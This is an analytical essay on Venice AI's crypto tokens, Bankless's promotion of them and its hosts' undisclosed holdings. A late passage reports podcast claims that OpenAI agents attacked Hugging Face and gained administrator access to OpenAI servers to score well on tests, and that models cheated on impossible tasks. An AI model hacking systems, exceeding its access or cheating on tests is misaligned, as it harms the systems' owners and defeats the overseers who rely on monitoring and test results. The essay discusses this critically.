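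A developer whose program uses $10 of inference a day, or $3,650 a year, needs ten DIEM. At the prices given in *Venice*, which Forster and Koh (2026) wrote for the investment firm Spartan that August, creating ten DIEM meant locking VVV worth $62,830. The locked tokens would still earn 80% of the usual staking rewards, and the developer could get them back at any time by destroying the DIEM, though the tokens might be worth much less by then.

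Buying ten DIEM from other holders would have cost $13,620, less than a quarter as much. If the developer used the full credit every day, it would add up to that sum after 1,362 days, or about three years and nine months. That price was low for a daily credit meant to last for ever, perhaps because buyers doubted that Venice would survive, that they would use all the credit, or that $1 would keep buying as much inference. Venice sets the prices charged against the credit, which Forster and Koh found were typically about 20% above those of the underlying models.

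Token holders have no say in such decisions. Forster and Koh note that VVV holders have no governance rights and no claim on the company's assets. Ordinary customers who dislike a change can leave fairly easily, because Venice's API uses the same format as OpenAI's and developers can switch their programs to another service. DIEM holders can leave only by selling their tokens or, if they created the tokens themselves, by destroying them to get VVV back. A change bad enough to drive them out would probably lower the price of both tokens.

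## Bankless's support for Venice and the reaction in crypto circles in 2026

Bankless covered Venice in 2026 largely because its token was rising. In their weekly news episode in late May, Adams and Hoffman discussed three tokens that were doing well in a weak market: Venice's VVV, the privacy coin Zcash (ZEC) and HYPE, the token of the trading platform Hyperliquid. Bankless titled this segment "Pockets of Bullishness in Crypto" in its show notes.

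VVV reached a total value of $1.6 billion when Venice launched it in January 2025, according to Cointelegraph's *Venice AI token that gives private access to DeepSeek*. By early February 2026 it was worth about a tenth of that, going by yyctrader's figures in *Venice AI Surges Above $600 Million Valuation*, but it then nearly quadrupled in a month. It rose 35% on 2 March, after Voorhees announced that OpenClaw was recommending Venice as a private source of models. DIEM hit a record $895 in the same rally, according to Whale Alert's *Venice (VVV) jumps 35% to $640M FDV* (2026).

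In mid-May Bankless published an article on VVV and DIEM as investments, arguing that growing demand for inference would benefit VVV because DIEM can be created only from locked VVV. By August, though, DIEM was far cheaper to buy than to create, so demand for inference could grow substantially without increasing demand for VVV.

### Hoffman's envelopes

Hoffman made a fuller case on 23 May in "Venice AI Is Applied Cypherpunk", an essay in the Bankless newsletter *What the Cypherpunks Saw Coming* (2026). The essay starts from an old comparison. A person who uses an envelope seems to have something to hide when everyone else sends postcards, but not when everyone uses envelopes. Privacy therefore works best as the default, and Hoffman thought Venice could make it the default for AI.

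Comparing Venice to a sealed envelope overstates the privacy of its default mode, which is closer to a forwarding service that removes the return address but doesn't stop the carrier from reading the letter. Only the end-to-end encrypted mode resembles a sealed envelope, and Hoffman's warning about opting in applies to the users who choose it.

He also predicted that AI companies, once public, would exploit what users tell them. He argued that they work for their users for now because venture capital and subscriptions fund them, but that they would later owe a duty to shareholders and look for ways to profit from the data. He pointed to the history of social media and to people's distrust of OpenAI's plan for ads in ChatGPT, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that ads would not influence answers.

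The worry is reasonable, but a duty to shareholders does not force a company to abuse its customers' data. Shareholders also lose money if customers leave, and business customers especially pay for confidentiality. Hoffman's prediction also applies to Venice more than he allowed. Less than six weeks later, Venice took venture capital, which put it at the stage when, on his account, an AI company is still on its users' side. Venice's best defence is that it keeps no conversations to exploit, though it could change that policy.

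Hoffman's description of how Venice works was partly wrong. He wrote that a prompt travels through a blockchain protocol instead of a profit-seeking company. Every prompt goes through a proxy run by Venice, a profit-seeking company, while the blockchain records who owns VVV and DIEM. A few lines later he conceded that Venice "isn't a true protocol", has centralized operators and needs a team to maintain it, but he admired it for making the product as much like a protocol as possible.

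That concession considerably weakens his argument. The essay ends with the cypherpunks' lesson that people have to build their own privacy because nobody will grant it out of kindness, but most of Venice's customers rely on a company to grant it.

### What Hoffman owned

Hoffman had a financial interest in the token. By the time of the May episode, he had sold the last of his ETH, Ethereum's currency. He later wrote on X that he had "immediately" put about half of the money into VVV, NEAR, ZEC and HYPE, according to MEXC's *Bankless Co-Founder Reveals New Crypto Portfolio After Ethereum Sale* (2026). So when he published the essay, he almost certainly held both VVV and NEAR, the token of the network linked to NEAR AI, whose sealed computers he had credited for Venice's privacy.

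The essay mentioned neither holding. A standing notice under the newsletter said that the Bankless team holds crypto assets and linked to a list. Bankless' *Disclosures* promises weekly updates and covers any crypto asset that makes up more than 5% of a main contributor's portfolio. Adams and Hoffman say there that they are investors and "not journalists", and that owning assets gives their work integrity. Owning VVV suggests that Hoffman believed what he wrote, but it also gave him a reason to want his readers to believe it.

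Bankless also earns money from related companies. Coinbase sponsored the May episode. It created Base, the blockchain that carries VVV and DIEM. NEAR was a sponsor by September.

Some Ethereum supporters objected to Hoffman's new portfolio, and one suggested he had become a short-term trader. Hoffman replied that he had kept his last investment thesis for eight years and was entitled to a new one.

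### Proudman and Jon on Bankless

On 8 June Bankless released an episode about Venice in which Voorhees did not appear. The guests were Jon, Venice's head of strategy, and Jesse Proudman, its chief technology officer, whom SiliconANGLE names as Venice's other founder. Proudman had earlier sold a cloud company to IBM.

*Venice's Plan to Take on OpenAI*, a Bankless article by staff writer David Christopher, describes a plan for Venice to win over consumers first and AI agents second. Consumers would come for privacy, fewer refusals and a choice of models in one place. Agents would then buy the same inference in far larger amounts, since an agent working alone for twelve hours may call a model thousands of times, while a person sends a few prompts. An agent could pay per use through x402, a payment standard for software, or hold DIEM and draw its credit every day. Demand from subscribers would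 also help Venice serve agents by giving it better access to computing power.

Christopher liked the plan and reported no objection from the host. The host may have asked harder questions than Christopher's short, friendly write-up shows, but some of the claims in it needed an objection.

One argument was that Venice has no incentive to hoard data because it does not compete with a model of its own. But Voorhees had said in March that the hard part of offering privacy was being unable to learn from users, and their data would be especially useful to a company that promises to send each customer to the best model for the job. Venice therefore deserves more credit for giving up this data than it would if it had no use for it.

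Christopher also wrote that other resellers could not copy Venice's private and uncensored inference, but much of it comes from outside suppliers. Anyone can download an open-weight model with its refusals removed, and Phala, which runs sealed machines for Venice, appears to have supplied OpenRouter too. His argument was stronger on Venice's paying subscribers, who are harder for a competitor to replicate.

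Selling to AI agents raises a more serious problem, which is that they might use Venice to commit crimes. Hoffman had praised Venice in his essay for letting token holders buy inference with no sign-up or identity check, even if they were not human. But on 2 March Haseeb Qureshi, a partner at the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, had told him in Bankless' *Haseeb Quereshi* (2026) that agents can commit crime more easily than humans because nobody can put them in jail. If he is right, private inference with few refusals and no identity checks would suit a criminal agent well. Hoffman's best reply is that agents act for people and will have even more information about their owners than chatbots do. That is a good reason to protect an owner's data, but it does not require Venice to serve agents whose owners nobody can identify.

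### The June withdrawal and a critic on X

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, as Lawfare recounted that October. Venice's token, VVV, climbed to $17.70, 40% above its low for the week, according to *Venice Token (VVV) Price Jumps as US Bans Anthropic Fable for Foreigners* (2026) from BanklessTimes, a news site unconnected with the podcast. That was its highest price since 8 June, so VVV was only regaining a level it had reached before the withdrawal.

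The withdrawal is better evidence for Voorhees's argument than the price is, because it showed that a government could take a leading model away from the public almost overnight. But Venice depends on Anthropic for access to Claude, so it could not have supplied the missing models. Its customers would have had to use open-weight models instead, and the episode supported that part of Voorhees's argument.

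A critic who posts on X as Dougie (2026) reconsidered Venice that same week. Dougie had wanted it to be a base layer that other services could build on and nobody could block, but now thought it was closer to an app or a router. Dougie argued that when a DeFi app censors users, they still hold their assets and can reach the same markets another way. Someone Venice turned away could likewise use an open-weight model elsewhere. But DIEM buys inference only from Venice, so a holder would have to sell it first.

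Voorhees had been less relaxed about apps in 2022, when he opposed the licensing of DeFi websites.

### The funding round

On 1 July Venice announced that it had raised $65 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Dragonfly, Qureshi's firm, led the round, which was Venice's first from outside investors. Venice planned to bring "private, unrestricted intelligence" to more people and agents. By August it was profitable and had more than 4 million active users, according to Forster and Koh. They put its revenue at over $100 million a year in one place and $70 million in another.

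Many VVV holders objected to the round. Forster and Koh explain that these holders had thought of the token as something like a share, and as what tied Venice's interests to their own. They accepted that the company had to reinvest much of what it earned. But outside investors now owned part of the business, while token holders still owned none.

VVV holders benefit indirectly from Venice's revenue, because Venice uses some of it to buy and destroy VVV, which makes the remaining tokens scarcer. In July it was spending on these purchases at a rate of about $5.4 million a year, or 5% to 8% of revenue, depending on which revenue figure is right. About 60% of that spending was at Venice's discretion.

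The full supply of VVV, including tokens still to be issued, was worth $1.1 billion in August, about 204 times the yearly spending. That was slightly more than the whole company's July valuation, even though the token gave buyers no claim on the company. Forster and Koh work for an investment firm and admire Venice, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

The holders could not point to a broken contract. A token with a claim on profits would also look much more like a share, and the SEC had already penalized Voorhees for selling unregistered shares. Still, Bankless had told its readers in May that VVV was the "upstream capital asset", which could easily encourage the misunderstanding that the token carried such a claim.

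### Adams and Hoffman on AI risk

While Bankless was promoting Venice, its hosts were still thinking about Yudkowsky. In August the hosts of Validated, a podcast from the Solana blockchain's website, invited Hoffman to discuss anything but crypto. AI took up about twenty of the 45 minutes, according to the timestamps in *OUT OF SCOPE Ep. 2* (2026). Hoffman and the hosts spent more than eight minutes on Yudkowsky and AI doom, then discussed the values of base models (models that developers have not yet adjusted for use) and what it would mean to win the AI race. The notes do not record whether Hoffman had come to accept Yudkowsky's warning.

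Adams was more explicit in the first week of September, when Qureshi was filling in for Hoffman for a second week. OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra while they were recording. Adams said he used to look forward to every new model but was starting to feel uneasy about them, which was odd for a lifelong technophile. He traced the change to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

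Adams and Qureshi said on Bankless that OpenAI's own AI agents had carried out the attack and had also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's servers. The agents seemed to have done it only to score well on tests. Adams recalled Yudkowsky's interview and admitted that when Claude went down earlier that day, he had wondered about a rogue swarm of agents.

Qureshi called the attack a Fukushima for AI enthusiasts, an accident that shook even people who had dismissed the danger. He blamed OpenAI's weak monitoring, among other missteps. He also thought models were most likely to misbehave when given an impossible task, like a prisoner who must solve a famous mathematical problem within a week or die. OpenAI reported that Astra almost never cheated on such tasks, while an earlier model had cheated often. Qureshi saw this as progress but did not consider the problem solved.

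All this is hard to reconcile with Bankless's enthusiasm for Venice. If weak monitoring let OpenAI's agents keep running unnoticed, Venice's inability to monitor agents in its encrypted mode matters. In June Christopher wrote about agents working alone for hours as a source of revenue, and in September Adams worried about what such agents might do. The open-weight models in Venice's encrypted mode are weaker than Astra, so the danger there is smaller for now. Voorhees could add that OpenAI's tight control of its models did not prevent the attack, but that failure is a reason to improve control of dangerous models and hardly supports letting more people run them unobserved.

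Adams still sympathised with Voorhees's views on privacy. In the same episode he read out a post in which Voorhees called identity checks a scam that endangers millions of innocent people. Someone had just leaked 153 million driver's licences, and Adams asked when the US government would give up on such checks. The leak illustrates the danger of the "honeypots" that Voorhees had warned about in 2024. Neither Adams nor Qureshi mentioned during that exchange that Dragonfly had invested in Venice. They were not discussing the company, but listeners had reason to want to know about the investment. Qureshi also co-hosts *The Chopping Block*, the Unchained programme that had interviewed Voorhees in March.

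Voorhees feared a ban, and Qureshi said that wide use protects a technology from one better than anything else, including any law. He said no president could now ban ChatGPT, however much they wanted to. Crypto was not yet safe in that way, because only 10% to 15% of Americans owned any. By that test Venice was not safe either, with some 4 million users worldwide, so its plan to win consumers first could help protect it from a ban as well as build its business.

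### The September record

VVV reached a record $27 around 9 September, after a New York University mathematician's dispute with OpenAI over a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, according to Yellow News' *Venice Token Hits Record $27 After NYU Mathematician Confronts OpenAI* (2026). Distrust of OpenAI may have led some people to buy VVV, but the order of events does not prove it.

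People could also buy VVV without caring whether Voorhees was right about censorship. Forster and Koh point out that investors who want to bet on AI inference through crypto have few other credible tokens to choose from. Venice had also cut the number of new VVV tokens it created from 14 million a year at launch to 3 million a year by August, and it planned to reduce it further to 2 million on 1 October.

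The price did not measure how well Venice protected its users either. VVV set its record only weeks after Bednar's critical audit of the encrypted mode, when that mode still contained the flaw that KTibow would report in November.
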